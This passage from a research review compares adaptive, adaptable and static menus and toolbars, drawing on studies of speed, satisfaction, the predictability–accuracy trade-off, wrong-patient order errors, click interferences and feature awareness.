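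Results for the adaptable menus depended on when people used them. Participants who had already used the adaptive menus were 27 to 29 seconds faster with the adaptable menus than with the adaptive ones, and about as fast as with the static ones. Those who started with the adaptable menus were 42 seconds slower with them than with the static ones, and their times with the adaptable and adaptive menus did not differ significantly. The likely reason is that three of the 27 participants did not customize the menus at all and two customized only one of the three. Four of these five had started with the adaptable menus and had not yet seen how much a good top section helps.

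The times also leave out the time spent customizing. *Comparing Static, Adaptable, and Adaptive Menus* (Findlater, 2004), a thesis that describes the experiment in more detail, reports that the 22 people who customized properly spent an average of 150 seconds on it. With their customized menus, they took 26 seconds less per 200 selections than with the adaptive menus, so they would need about 1,150 selections to make up the time. At the assistant's rate of 200 selections in about four weeks, that would take more than five months.

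Findlater and McGrenere chose the static menus' top items by counting what each participant was about to select, which they acknowledge would be difficult in practice. This gave the static menus an advantage that real menus don't have. The fixed menu in the simulation by Hui and colleagues had the same advantage. The adaptive menus started each round with the same four items as the static ones, then changed. The experiment therefore mainly shows how much time people lose when a menu departs from an ideal layout. Some of that loss comes from popular items ending up in the lower section rather than from disruption.

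Findlater made a more realistic comparison in a follow-up experiment with 30 people in three groups. In the second round of 200 selections, the group using ordinary menus took an average of 413 seconds, the group using adaptive split menus took 356, and the group using the ideal static ones took 323. The adaptive menus were 14 percent faster than the ordinary ones, a significant difference. The difference between the adaptive and static menus was not significant, but with only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

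A designer who can't predict what people will need may therefore do better with an adaptive split menu than with an ordinary one, at least for new users. But the made-up menus used unrelated words, which put the ordinary menus at a disadvantage because there were no related items to group. Word lists related commands such as "Save" and "Save As" together, which helps people find them.

In the first experiment, people's opinions of the menus did not match how fast they worked with them. Fifteen people liked the adaptable menus best, eight the adaptive ones and only four the static ones, even though the static ones were ideal. Fifteen people also called the adaptive menus the most frustrating, compared with ten for the static menus and one for the adaptable ones, and six complained that the adaptive menus were inconsistent. Sixteen thought they had been most efficient with the adaptable menus,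 although these were no faster than the static ones. Witten and colleagues describe a similar result with a program that predicted what people were about to type. Some people took longer with it, but the great majority said they liked it and thought it was speeding them up. The fact that people like an adaptive feature is therefore weak evidence that it saves them time.

### Copying, moving and highlighting

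In Findlater and McGrenere's adaptive menus, someone who looked for a promoted item in its usual place would not find it there. Gajos and colleagues tested a design that left the original in place and put a copy somewhere more convenient. They built three adaptive versions of the toolbars in Word XP:

- The copying version had an extra toolbar with copies of up to eight promoted commands. Everything else stayed where it was.
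- The moving version took commands out of pop-up menus and put them on the main toolbar. The other buttons shifted to make room, and so did the items left in the menu.
- The highlighting version turned promoted buttons magenta without moving them. If a command was inside a pop-up menu, the button that opened the menu also changed colour.

In the first of two experiments, 26 experienced Office users completed flowcharts, marked up tables of quotations and edited posters with each version and with the unchanged toolbars. The tasks were realistic, so people spent much of the time thinking about what to do, and their times hardly differed, except that highlighting was slower in the quotations task, probably because of software problems.

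Satisfaction differed more, with participants rating copying significantly higher than highlighting or the unchanged toolbars. Copying also came first when they ranked all four versions. However, it was not rated significantly higher than moving, nor was moving rated significantly higher than the unchanged toolbars. Some people liked being able to ignore the extra toolbar. Others preferred moving because a promoted button appeared near its old place, where they would see it without searching. Several participants said they felt disoriented when buttons disappeared from the menus or changed places.

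To measure speed more precisely, the researchers gave eight expert users a simpler task. The screen showed a picture of a command, and the participant had to find and click that command as quickly as possible. Each trial had 52 commands, and the first 12 did not count. The researchers left out highlighting because they could not make it run as fast as the other versions. Copying was significantly faster than the unchanged toolbars and moving was only marginally faster, but copying and moving did not differ significantly. Both worked better when the system's predictions were more accurate.

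The experiment therefore does not show that copying is faster than moving. Gajos and colleagues argue that moving should have had the advantage, because it promoted only hard-to-reach commands, while the extra toolbar could also fill with copies of buttons that were already visible. They suggest that people did well with copying because the familiar parts of the interface stayed the same. Their argument is stronger for the first experiment than for the timed one, where every command was inside a pop-up menu, so the extra toolbar had no visible buttons to copy.

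Many participants in the timed experiment complained that copying made them look in two places for each command. Sears and Shneiderman considered copying in 1994 and doubted that it would help, because people seemed to look through the top section of a split menu first, whichever item they wanted. But their menus did not change from day to day. When the top section keeps changing, people cannot be sure whether an item is there, but with copying they can always find it in its usual place.

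### Why the results conflict

The main comparisons differ in several ways at once:

| Study | What changed, and how often | Compared with | Speed of the changed layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg and Witten | Ranges in a large directory, after each look-up | Directory that did not adapt | Faster |
| Somberg | Whole menu, between selections | Fixed positions | Alphabetical and popularity orders faster at first, slower after practice |
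| Mitchell and Shneiderman | Whole menu, as people used it | Fixed alphabetical menu | Slower in the first set of tasks, no difference in the second |
| Sears and Shneiderman, field studies | A few popular fonts moved, once | Alphabetical menu | 17 to 58 percent faster |
| Findlater and McGrenere | Four top items, up to once per selection | Ideal static split menu | 8 percent slower |
| Findlater | Four top items, up to once per selection | Ordinary menu | 14 percent faster |
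| Gajos and colleagues | Commands moved or copied, continually | Unchanged toolbars | Copying faster, moving marginally faster |

The difference between copying and moving items does not explain all the results, because moving items does not always slow people down. People became faster when Sears and Shneiderman moved items, and Greenberg and Witten's directory did well even though it redrew its menus after every look-up. Copying still seems the safer choice, mainly because people liked it and it leaves the old layout intact.

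Gajos and colleagues think the two kinds of split menu performed so differently because they changed at different rates. Sears and Shneiderman changed their menus once, while Findlater and McGrenere's could change after every selection, which made them harder to predict. But Sears and Shneiderman compared their split menus with alphabetical ones, while Findlater and McGrenere compared theirs with an ideal split menu. When Findlater compared the rapidly changing menus with ordinary ones, the changing menus also performed better, so the different baselines explain at least part of the conflict between the results.

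The rate of change probably still matters. Findlater and McGrenere's static and adaptive menus started with the same items at the top, and people were faster with the static ones. However, none of these experiments varied only the rate. The closest was the first experiment by Gajos and colleagues, in which half the participants had toolbars that promoted the most recently used commands and the other half had toolbars that promoted the most frequently used ones. The frequency rule changed the toolbars a little less often, but the researchers found no difference between the two.

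A single change can also slow people down if it comes after they have learned the layout. Lee and Yoon (2004) asked people to select items from seven-item menus, then rearranged the menus two-thirds of the way through to suit a new set of popular items. According to Human Factors International's summary of the study, *Are we there yet?*, split menus were the fastest overall and participants liked them best, but after the change people did worse with them than with traditional menus. Folded menus, which hide the less popular items much as Office 2000 did, had the same problem.

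Lee and Yoon also tested *temporal* menus, which show the popular items first, in their usual positions, and fill in the rest around them after a short delay. People coped better with the change in both these menus and the traditional ones. The temporal menus emphasized popular items without moving them, so the positions people had learned were still correct when the system changed its choice of items.

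People's existing knowledge of the layout explains more of the results than the rate of change does. In Somberg's experiment, rearranged menus lost their advantage as people practised, and the telephone directory had too many entries to learn. Participants in Findlater and McGrenere's experiment said that adaptive menus are fast "before you know where things are really". Findlater and McGrenere also mention Jim Warren's model, which predicted that adaptive split menus would save physicians time in a diagnosis system. The model assumed that the physicians did not know the menus well enough to anticipate where items would be.

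People quickly become attached to a layout. In her follow-up experiment, Findlater let participants customize their menus after 200 selections. Five made no changes, explaining that they already knew where the items were and that customizing the menus would be inefficient.

Two results do not seem to fit this explanation. Mitchell and Shneiderman's participants were slower with the changing menus at the start, when they had hardly any habits to disrupt, but those menus also lacked the alphabetical order that helps newcomers search an unfamiliar menu efficiently. In the field studies, people who had used the alphabetical font menus for years still became faster with split menus, but they used the menus only occasionally, and the menus changed only once, so they had weeks to learn the new positions.

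Rearranging a menu therefore helps most when the existing order is poor and people have not yet learned where things are. Once they have, further changes are less useful and disrupt more of what they know.

### Habits that take years to form

Findlater and McGrenere's participants spent about 12 minutes with each kind of menu. They got through four weeks' worth of the assistant's selections in five or six minutes, so they had little time to forget where anything was. At work, someone may use a command once a month, and an adaptive menu can change many times between uses. Participants were also told exactly which word to select. Findlater adds that people at work switch between tasks and deal with interruptions, and that almost all the participants were students.

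The assistant whose records the researchers used had worked with Word since 1987 and spent three to five hours a day on word processing. The students repeated the assistant's selections with unfamiliar labels, so they had none of the assistant's habits. This made the comparison between menus fairer, but it also removed the habits that a silent change would disrupt most. In the experiment by Hui and colleagues, the people who lost the most time did so because they knew the old locations best, but even they had practised selecting each item at most 16 times.

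Short experiments may also understate the benefits of adaptive menus. The system started afresh in each round, and Findlater calculates that the two most frequent items in the busiest menu took an average of 18 selections from that menu to settle. A menu in daily use would go through this only once. Over several months, people might learn the system's rule well enough to predict what it will do.

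Field studies last longer, but the ones described here leave the question open. Sears and Shneiderman followed people for nine weeks and changed their menus only once. McGrenere, Baecker and Booth compared the adaptive menus of Word 2000 with a version in which people chose their own commands, but they did not compare speed. Of their participants, 65 percent preferred to choose for themselves, 15 percent preferred the adaptive menus and 20 percent asked for menus that never changed. Gajos and colleagues point out that the two versions offered very different numbers of commands, so participants may have been reacting to Word's complexity and not to its changing menus.

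## Whether better predictions make up for unpredictability

Most of the systems in these experiments used a simple rule to choose what to promote, such as whatever the person had used most recently. Users can work out such a rule and foresee what it will do. Software that learns from many signals at once may predict better, but its users often can't tell why it chose one item over another. Bridle and McCreath (2006), in *Inducing shortcuts on a mobile phone interface*, considered a similar trade-off between making a phone as efficient as possible and keeping its shortcuts stable, and therefore predictable. A designer who has to choose needs to know how much predictability a gain in accuracy is worth, where accuracy is the share of occasions on which the promoted items include the one the user needs.

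### A toolbar with and without a rule

Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, tested this with 23 people who knew Office-style programs well. Participants had to find and click pictured buttons inside pop-up menus, nearly the same task as in the timed 2006 experiment by Gajos and colleagues. An extra toolbar at the top right held copies of eight buttons, and at most one of them changed after each click. The toolbar was far enough from the menus that people had to look across the screen to check whether it held the button they needed.

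Each participant completed four sets of 60 clicks. The toolbar held the button they needed 50 percent of the time in two sets and 70 percent of the time in the other two. At each level of accuracy, it showed the most recently used buttons in one set and changed at random in the other. The random version represented the worst case, an algorithm that nobody can predict. The researchers planned its contents in advance to keep its accuracy at 50 or 70 percent.

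| | Random, 50% | Recent use, 50% | Random, 70% | Recent use, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the set | 196 s | 199 s | 176 s | 177 s |
| Use of the toolbar when it held the target | 69% | 73% | 89% | 84% |
| "In control" (out of 7) | 3.19 | 4.41 | 4.27 | 5.05 |
| "Frustrating" (out of 7) | 4.23 | 3.50 | 2.55 | 2.73 |
| Knew when the toolbar would help (out of 7) | 1.95 | 3.24 | 2.64 | 4.24 |

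On average, higher accuracy cut the time from 197 to 177 seconds and raised use of the toolbar from 71 to 86 percent. Predictability had no significant effect on either. It did raise the feeling of control from 3.7 to 4.7, but higher accuracy raised it almost as much, and only accuracy made the toolbar significantly less frustrating. The researchers had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for both satisfaction and use.

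After a random set, in which the toolbar followed no rule, 11 of the 23 people said without prompting that it was random, confusing or otherwise unpredictable. Many still assumed that it had a purpose and was trying to "guess" or "help".

The researchers also tracked the eye movements of 16 participants in some extra sets. With the random toolbar, people looked there first and failed to find the button 41 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when it showed recent buttons. Someone who always checked the toolbar would have failed about 40 percent of the time, so the rule seems to have helped people judge when to look. But the sample was small, and any benefit was too slight to show up in the task times.

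### The case for accurate but opaque predictions

In *Decision-Theoretic User Interface Generation*, Gajos, Weld and Wobbrock (2008) presented this result to AI researchers as an answer to warnings that machine learning would make interfaces confusing. They argued that users may accept less predictability if accuracy improves enough. The experiment's most direct comparison supports them. People were 23 seconds faster with the random toolbar at 70 percent accuracy than with the rule-based one at 50 percent, and they found the random one more useful and less frustrating. Taken at face value, this means a designer should use the most accurate model available, even if no one can understand it.

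Gajos and Weld (2008) are more cautious in *Usable AI*, where they limit the finding to "that particular design" and expect an accurate algorithm to do better still if it also seems predictable. The researchers also warn in the original paper that a gain in accuracy cannot fully offset a loss of predictability, because the two affect different aspects of satisfaction. In the table, 20 points of extra accuracy almost made up for the missing rule in how much control people felt (4.27 compared with 4.41), but less so in how well they knew when the toolbar would have what they needed (2.64 compared with 3.24).

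Even the recent-use toolbar was not very predictable. People's ratings of how well they knew when it would help averaged 3.74, below the middle of the scale. To predict its contents, they had to remember the last eight different buttons they had clicked. A toolbar that never changed would have been much easier to predict, but the experiment did not include one.

A learned model may also improve accuracy by less than 20 points. *Ephemeral Adaptation* (Findlater, Moffatt et al., 2009) cites limited data suggesting that three well-chosen items can cover nearly 90 percent of selections in Microsoft Word. If a simple rule already covers that many, a better model can add at most about ten points.

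The most serious problem with applying the result to rearranged workspaces is that the toolbar held only copies, so users could still reach every button the usual way. Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, call an adaptation *elective* if users can ignore it and *mandatory* if they can't. Users who ignore an elective toolbar can work as before, and those who check it without finding what they need lose only the time it takes to look. A program that silently moves a command or a file makes a mandatory change. The 2008 experiment therefore measured the harm unpredictability does in an optional feature, where it is likely to be smallest.

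### Designs that make wrong predictions costly

An earlier experiment shows how much the harm from a wrong prediction depends on the design. Tsandilas and schraefel (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, asked 12 people to find country names in randomly ordered lists of 50. The system highlighted four or eight names, and the right one was among them 60, 80 or 100 percent of the time. In one version, the remaining names stayed at their normal size. In the second, they shrank from 18 pixels high to as little as 3, and a lens enlarged the ones people were browsing.

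Five selections took an average of 11.7 seconds at 100 percent accuracy, 21.3 at 80 percent and 29.1 at 60 percent. Shrinking was slightly faster than plain highlighting when the system was always right, because people moved the mouse a shorter distance. But its performance fell more steeply as accuracy dropped, because people took much longer to select a name the system had wrongly shrunk.

Participants also made more mistakes when the system shrank the other items, even though the predictions were the same. Across the 60 and 80 percent accuracy levels, they made about 3.6 errors per hundred selections with shrinking and 1.5 with plain highlighting (105 and 42 errors, each in 2,880 selections). The researchers attributed the difference to the smaller area people had to click on.

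Wrong predictions made the correct ones less useful. People took 2.31 seconds to select a correctly highlighted name when the system was always right, but 2.70 seconds when it was right 60 percent of the time. Sometimes they overlooked the highlighted name and searched the whole list. Delays of more than eight seconds on correctly highlighted names occurred 78 times at 60 percent accuracy, 36 times at 80 percent and never at 100 percent. Tsandilas and schraefel think people relied less on the suggestions once they had seen them fail. At 60 percent accuracy, nine of the 12 participants believed the system was wrong more than half the time.

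Some of this effect may be due to unpredictability. Findlater and Gajos point out that the system highlighted random names whenever it was wrong, so the less accurate versions may also have seemed less predictable. The experiment had no version without highlighting, so it can't show how accurate the suggestions must be to be worthwhile.

Wrong predictions do less harm when items stay in place and at full size. Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues tested menus in which the less likely items fade in over a fraction of a second, much like Lee and Yoon's temporal menus. These were faster than ordinary menus when predictions were 79 percent accurate, and not significantly slower at 50 percent. The researchers note that adaptive split menus, by contrast, can be slower than ordinary menus when accuracy is low.

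### When the right item is in a new place

When a system moves items instead of copying them, even a correct prediction can slow people down. A rough calculation using the 2008 results shows how much this could matter. People made about 35 percent of their selections from the less accurate toolbar (0.50 × 0.71) and 60 percent from the more accurate one (0.70 × 0.86), a difference of 12 to 15 selections per set, depending on whether the times include the warm-up clicks. Each set took 20 seconds less with the more accurate toolbar, so each extra toolbar selection saved roughly 1.5 seconds.

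Now suppose the system had moved those buttons out of their menus. In the experiment by Hui and colleagues, moving a well-known item to the top of a menu cost people about 2.6 seconds. If *u* is the share of correct promotions for which the user still looks in the old place first, the average saving at the first use after a move is

1.5 − 2.6*u* seconds

The saving disappears when *u* reaches 0.58. In the 2008 experiment, people passed over the toolbar 14 to 29 percent of the time when it held the right button. Gajos and Chauncey (2017), in *The Influence of Personality Traits and Cognitive Load*, found a similar rate of about 20 percent among 16,373 online volunteers using a toolbar that was 50 percent accurate. The rate ranged from 18 percent among people who most enjoyed demanding mental tasks to 29 percent among those who enjoyed them least. If people overlooked moved items as often as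 this, accurate predictions would still save time on average.

But these participants had a clearly marked toolbar to check, and the online volunteers had read instructions explaining how it worked. After a silent move, users may look in the old place first nearly every time, and a correct prediction then slows them by about 1.1 seconds. The margin is also much smaller within a single menu, where moving an item from tenth place to first saves only about 0.25 seconds by the earlier estimate. People would have to go straight to the new place more than 90 percent of the time for that move to save time overall. Greater accuracy can't remove this delay, because it occurs when the prediction is right. Later uses can make up the lost time only if the item stays in its new place.

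Accuracy still helps when items move. In the timed 2006 experiment by Gajos and colleagues, people using the version that moved buttons were significantly faster at 70 percent accuracy than at 30. But the toolbar followed the same rule at both levels, promoting recently used commands, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy can compensate for the lack of a rule. The two levels also came from different sequences of commands, and Findlater and Gajos note that this may have changed other aspects of the toolbar's behaviour.

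More recent software can make much larger changes. *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a system that can move and regroup items throughout menus of up to 20 entries. According to the paper, unexpected changes can temporarily slow people down and lead them to reject the feature.

Accurate predictions can also leave people knowing less about the rest of the program. Findlater and Gajos report that people who used highly accurate split menus were less aware of the features they had not used. In a follow-up study, high accuracy also made people perform worse on new tasks. An experiment that only repeats the same kind of task will not reveal this drawback.

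### Helping people understand the system

Explaining a system's behaviour seems an obvious way to help people predict it. *Usability Trade-offs for Adaptive User Interfaces* (Paymans, Lindenberg and Neerincx, 2004) reports a test of this with 17 students who used a mobile video player. The player switched its sound, picture, subtitles, touch input and speech input on and off according to six conditions, including battery level, background noise and how discreet the user needed to be. One group had icons that showed which functions were active and, on request, why others were not. Everyone watched two half-hour videos, one in a laboratory furnished as a living room and the other at a bus stop.

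Before and after the videos, participants read ten scenarios and chose which of five combinations of functions would be active in each. Guessing would get two right on average. The group with the icons scored 5.38 before the videos and 3.50 afterwards, while the other group went from 4.67 to 4.22. Yet during the first video, the group with the icons understood what the player was doing significantly better. The researchers also say this group trusted the player significantly more, although the printed p-value is 0.36, which may be a misprint for 0.036.

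A likely explanation is that people who could see the player's current state had no need to learn the rule behind it. With so few participants and no reported significance test for the fall in scores, the study is weak evidence that explanations hinder learning. But it does show that people can find a system easier to use, and perhaps trust it more, without becoming better at predicting it. A label showing a file's current location would likewise help someone find it without helping them predict where the next file will go.

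Another approach is to let users set the rule themselves. *Say It or Grab It?* (2026) presents a mixed-reality system in which people describe in ordinary language how the interface should behave. The system turns the description into a policy and applies it continuously. Users then don't have to infer the rule from its effects, but they do have to check that the policy matches what they meant.

### An experiment that would settle the question

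To test whether accuracy makes up for unpredictability when items move, researchers would first need participants to learn a fixed layout thoroughly, over days rather than minutes. One group would then keep that layout. For everyone else, the system would start promoting items, moving them for half the participants and copying them for the other half. Within each half, participants would get a system with either higher or lower accuracy that followed either a simple rule or no rule they could detect. The researchers would not announce the changes, to reproduce a silent reorganization.

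Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues show how to control accuracy. They gave each participant the same underlying sequence of 126 selections with every menu and ran an ordinary prediction algorithm on it, which was right 64.5 percent of the time on average. They then changed 18 predictions to lower accuracy to 50 percent or raise it to 79 percent. Using one sequence for both levels avoids the problem with the 2006 experiment. An experiment on this question would also need the same number of moves in every condition, because predictability is separate from frequency of change. A recent-use rule, for example, is easy to understand but can change the layout after almost every click.

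The decisive test would repeat the 2008 comparison between an accurate system with no visible rule and a less accurate one with a simple rule, both when items are moved and when they are copied. If the accurate system were still faster when it moved items, and caused no more wrong-target errors, the case for opaque models would extend to rearranged workspaces. If it were faster only when it copied them, the 2008 result would apply only to shortcuts that users can ignore. Detecting that difference would probably take many more than 23 people. The tasks should also include commands that people know well but rarely need. These hardly affect average accuracy, and a system that predicts from frequent or recent use is likely to get them wrong.

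## Errors, missed information and danger

A 2004 experiment by Findlater and McGrenere found little sign that moving menu items makes people click on the wrong thing. Per 200 selections in the second round, participants made an average of 6.8 errors with static menus, 6.6 with adaptable ones and 6.9 with adaptive ones. Participants did not notice a clear difference either. Asked which menus had led to the fewest errors, ten people named the adaptable menus, nine the static ones and six the adaptive ones, a spread that could easily be due to chance.

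### What the task could detect

For each selection, the screen showed the names of a menu and an item, such as "Drinks" and "Cider", and the participant had to find that item. After a wrong choice, a red X appeared next to the names, and the participant had to select the right item before continuing, so a mistake caused only a short delay. The researchers promised the fastest third of participants an extra $10, which doubled their pay and gave people good reason to hurry. Participants made about one mistake in every 30 selections.

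The researchers would probably have noticed if the adaptive menus had doubled the number of misclicks, but they had almost no chance of noticing rare mistakes. In the invented example of the clinic clerk, a moved command led to one serious error in 10,000 selections. At that rate, the 27 participants would be expected to make about half a serious error in the 5,400 selections they made with each kind of menu in the second round, among some 185 ordinary errors. The totals also combined different kinds of mistakes, such as clicking one line too low and clicking where the item used to be.

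The task also left few ways for moved items to cause harm. Participants had formed few habits that could lead them to the wrong item, and the adaptive menus changed only after a selection, so nothing moved while people were pointing at it. Participants only had to find items that were in the menu, so nobody could wrongly conclude that one did not exist. At work, lists can change at any moment, and nobody tells users which items exist.

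Error counts from other experiments are inconclusive. Mitchell and Shneiderman's participants made more errors with a changing menu, but only at first. In Tsandilas and schraefel's experiment, adaptation caused extra errors by shrinking items, which left a smaller area to click on. The researchers thought that letting users lock the enlarging lens in place could solve the problem.

### When a practised movement lands on the wrong item

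After an AI system silently moves a command, a user who no longer reads the label may click in the usual place and trigger the command that replaced it. If the result looks similar, for instance because both commands close the menu and show a short confirmation, the user may not notice. The harm depends on what the wrong command does and how soon someone discovers the mistake.

People find practised movements hard to stop, even when they try. *Interaction Interferences* (Schmid, Malacria and colleagues, 2020) cites research on skilled typists, who seem unable to break off a familiar sequence such as "the" and the space after it when they receive a signal to stop. Users get no signal when a system silently moves a command, so it is plausible that they would click on the wrong one out of habit. The typing research does not measure how often this happens.

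Hospitals can provide real error rates because clinicians order drugs and tests by computer. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020) report in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* that clinicians place more than 99.9 percent of orders for the right patient. Even so, clinicians in the United States place an estimated 600,000 orders a year for the wrong patient. In emergency departments, the error rate may be as high as 2 per 1,000 orders.

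*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes how hospitals can count these errors automatically. A program searches the records for orders that a clinician placed, cancelled within 10 minutes, and then placed again for a different patient within the next 10. Clinicians in the researchers' health system placed 21.4 million orders in 2018, and 11,537 of them, or about one in 1,850, fitted a pattern like this.

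Researchers who interviewed clinicians shortly after they had placed a wrong-patient order found that interruptions accounted for 80.6 percent of the errors, and clicks on the name next to the intended one for only 10.6 percent. Focus groups and surveys had suggested that such clicks were the cause. If the same share applied to the 11,537 orders, clicks on a neighbouring name would explain about 1,200 of them, or one in every 17,500 orders placed.

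These figures show that trained people sometimes click on the wrong name when it matters, but so rarely that an experiment with 5,400 selections would probably not catch even one case. They do not measure the effect of adaptation, because Spector and colleagues do not attribute any of the errors to a list that had rearranged itself or compare changing lists with fixed ones. The method also misses mistakes that clinicians never correct. A practised click on a name that has moved may be especially likely to go uncorrected, because the clinician believes they chose the right patient.

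The researchers classify clicking on the wrong medication as a slip but give no separate rate for it. Their figures combine drug mix-ups with cancellations that were not errors. They did count 20,153 medication orders that clinicians cancelled and placed again with a different dose, but a clinician can get a dose wrong for many reasons unrelated to the screen's layout. An ordering screen that promoted frequently prescribed drugs might put one drug where a doctor expects another. These data can neither confirm nor rule out that possible danger.

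Experts have misjudged a similar risk before. Based on expert opinion, a 2016 US government guide recommended that record systems display only one patient's record at a time. A randomized trial covering 12.1 million orders by 3,356 clinicians then compared a limit of one open record with a limit of four. The stricter limit did not reduce wrong-patient errors. Claims that rearranged lists cause such errors should also be tested in randomized trials.

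There is better evidence for one safeguard, showing the patient's photograph on the screen. Salmasian and colleagues studied 2.6 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient errors when the record displayed a photograph. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40 percent lower odds of a likely wrong-patient order in a children's hospital system. Both studies were observational, so something else about the patients with photographs may explain part of the difference. A photograph identifies the patient wherever the name appears in a list, so it could also help a clinician catch an error caused by a moved name.

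### When a list changes just before a click

People can also hit the wrong item after finding the right one. For example, someone is about to open an email when a new message arrives, the list shifts down a line, and the click opens a different email. Schmid and colleagues call this an *interaction interference*. The interface changes what the user's action does, too late for the user to stop. An interference differs from an ordinary mistake because noticing the change does not help.

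An early experiment by Henry and Harrison, which Schmid and colleagues describe, shows how soon people commit to a movement. Participants moved a finger from their hip to the end of a string as quickly as possible after a signal, and took an average of 214 milliseconds to start. They could begin to slow the finger if a stop signal came 110 milliseconds after the first signal, but not if it came at 190 milliseconds, even though the finger had not yet moved.

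Schmid and colleagues tested 16 people using a computer mouse. Participants clicked on green targets as quickly and accurately as they could, but in about 15 percent of trials the target turned red and they had to avoid clicking. The software predicted the time of each click from the person's recent clicks on similar targets and changed the colour between 100 and 500 milliseconds before the predicted click. When the change came about 350 milliseconds before, people stopped only half the time. Even with 500 milliseconds' warning, they failed to stop in 19 percent of trials. The size and distance of the target made no significant difference.

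The 350-millisecond figure is approximate, because nobody can know exactly when a person who stopped would have clicked, and the predicted times were often off by 150 milliseconds or more. The researchers tried to correct for this and got about the same result. People at work may need more warning, because the participants knew a target might turn red, and a change in a list can be harder to see than a green square turning red.

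The risk depends on how often the software changes things while people are pointing at them. Suppose a program rearranges a list 20 times an hour at random moments and the user clicks on it 100 times an hour. If people cannot react to changes in the last 0.35 seconds, the expected number of affected clicks is

100 × 20 × 0.35 / 3,600 = 0.19 per hour

or about one every five hours. The number of wrong clicks would be lower, because some changes would leave the target where it was. A menu avoids the problem entirely if it changes only while it is closed. The menus in Office 2000 did not meet this condition, because the full list could open by itself just as the user went to click on a command.

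Schmid and colleagues also collected 30 examples of interferences from 25 people. Sixteen of the 25 found interferences very or extremely annoying. Participants rated the consequences as minor in most of the examples, but severe in four. One person tried to dismiss a notification that vanished at the last moment and pressed a call button instead. Another pressed Enter just as an installation window appeared, and had no way of finding out what they had agreed to. The researchers recruited people mainly through university and science mailing lists and relied on participants' memories, so the survey can't show how often such errors happen.

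Half of the examples came from delays, such as images that loaded late and pushed a link down the page, and most did not involve adaptation. The example most like a silent reorganization was a phone keyboard whose suggested words changed just as the user tapped one. The measured limits should still apply to adaptive systems, because the user has no more time to react when such a system makes the change.

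In six examples, another program took over the user's input, so keystrokes or clicks went to the wrong place or had no effect. This resembles a *mode error*, in which the user's action would be correct in one state of the system, but the system is in another. Researchers also study mode errors in aircraft cockpits.

Schmid and colleagues suggest that software could treat a click within about 400 milliseconds of a change as probably unintended, or postpone the change until the pointer has left the area. Loizeau, Malacria and Nancel (2024) tested simple rules for preventing accidental clicks on elements that appear just before the user clicks, in *GUI Behaviors to Minimize Pointing-based Interaction Interferences*. The rules reduced both these clicks and users' frustration.

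### When people do not know that something exists

A rearranged workspace can also make people miss something even when they don't click the wrong item. If the software puts the items they usually need within easy reach, they have less reason to look at the rest. When they later need something the software never promoted, they may not see it and may assume the program doesn't have it. This could have happened to Office 2000 users who did not realize they were looking at a shortened menu. If the missing item is a safety check, the result may be more serious than lost time.

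Findlater and McGrenere (2007), in *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, measured how much people knew about features they had not used. They cite a survey of 53 Word users in which many wanted unused functions "tucked away", but many also thought it important to be able to keep discovering new ones.

In the experiment, 30 people who had never made a PowerPoint presentation completed a simple task with one of three versions of the program. The full version had 260 commands. The reduced version had only the 44 that experienced users relied on most. The marked version had the same 44 working commands, but also showed many of the others with faded icons and a small "x". Everyone then did a longer task with the full version, taking 26 minutes on average. Afterward, participants saw a list of 20 real commands that neither task had required,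 mixed with five invented ones, and identified those they definitely remembered.

| First version used | Real commands remembered | Invented commands "remembered" | Corrected score (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 46% | 10% | 7.1 |
| Marked | 43% | 12% | 6.2 |
| Reduced | 36% | 24% | 3.1 |

The corrected score deducts points for claiming to remember invented commands. People who started with the reduced version scored significantly lower than those who used the full version throughout, even though both groups had just spent a long time with the full version. More than half of the gap comes from these deductions. There were only five invented commands and ten people in each group, so a few confident guesses could have changed the scores considerably. The people who started with the reduced version may have both remembered less and been unsure what they had seen.

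People probably learn what a program contains partly by coming across items while looking for others. During the simple task, people using the full version tried an average of 18.6 other items before finding the ones they needed, compared with 8.7 for those using the reduced version, though this difference was not quite significant. Nine of the ten people who started with the reduced version said they would rather keep using it than the full one. Users may therefore welcome a simpler workspace even though it leaves them knowing less about what the program can do.

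The researchers also looked for an effect on performance but found none. In the longer task, everyone had to find 18 advanced commands for the first time, and all three groups took about equally long. Findlater and McGrenere suggest that these commands were so hard to find that any effect of awareness was too small to detect.

In this experiment, the researchers chose which commands to hide, so the results show the effect of a reduced layout and not of adaptation. Their later finding that accurate adaptive menus reduce awareness of unused features is more direct evidence about adaptation. Findlater and Gajos add that when the predictions were less accurate, people were more aware of unused features but worked less efficiently.

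Findlater's thesis *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces* (2009) traces this line of research to interviews with long-term users of software they had customized themselves. So people can lose track of features even when they control the changes. But they at least knew about the commands they hid themselves, and may never have known about those the software hid silently.

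Findlater and Gajos think awareness of features matters most in complex programs that people are expected to master, and less in programs they use occasionally. That is reasonable if not knowing about a feature only makes people less efficient. But if the feature protects people from harm, awareness may matter just as much in a program they rarely open. These experiments measured recognition and performance, so they do not show how often people are harmed by not knowing about a feature.

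### Routine and unusual tasks while driving

How adaptation affects unusual tasks is particularly important in a car. In two experiments reported in *Benefits and costs of adaptive user interfaces*, Lavie and Meyer (2010) had people use an in-car information system while driving a simple simulator. They compared four versions of the system, from fully manual to fully adaptive, and measured how long the tasks took and how much the car's position in its lane varied.

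The fully adaptive version helped all drivers in routine situations, particularly older drivers, but their mental workload rose substantially and their performance suffered in unfamiliar situations to which the system had not adapted. Intermediate levels of adaptivity kept drivers more involved and helped them improve at both routine and unusual tasks. Lavie and Meyer still advise caution, because these levels can also cause problems in unusual situations.

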